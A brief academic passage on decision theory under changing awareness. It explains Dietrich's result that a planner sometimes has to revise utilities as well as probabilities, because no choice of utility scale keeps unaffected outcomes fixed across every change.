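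In earlier models of changing awareness, only probabilities changed. For a single change in awareness, the planner could choose the unit and zero of the utility scale so that unaffected outcomes kept their old utilities. But Dietrich shows that in general no choice of scales keeps them fixed across every change at once, so the planner sometimes has to revise utilities as well as probabilities.
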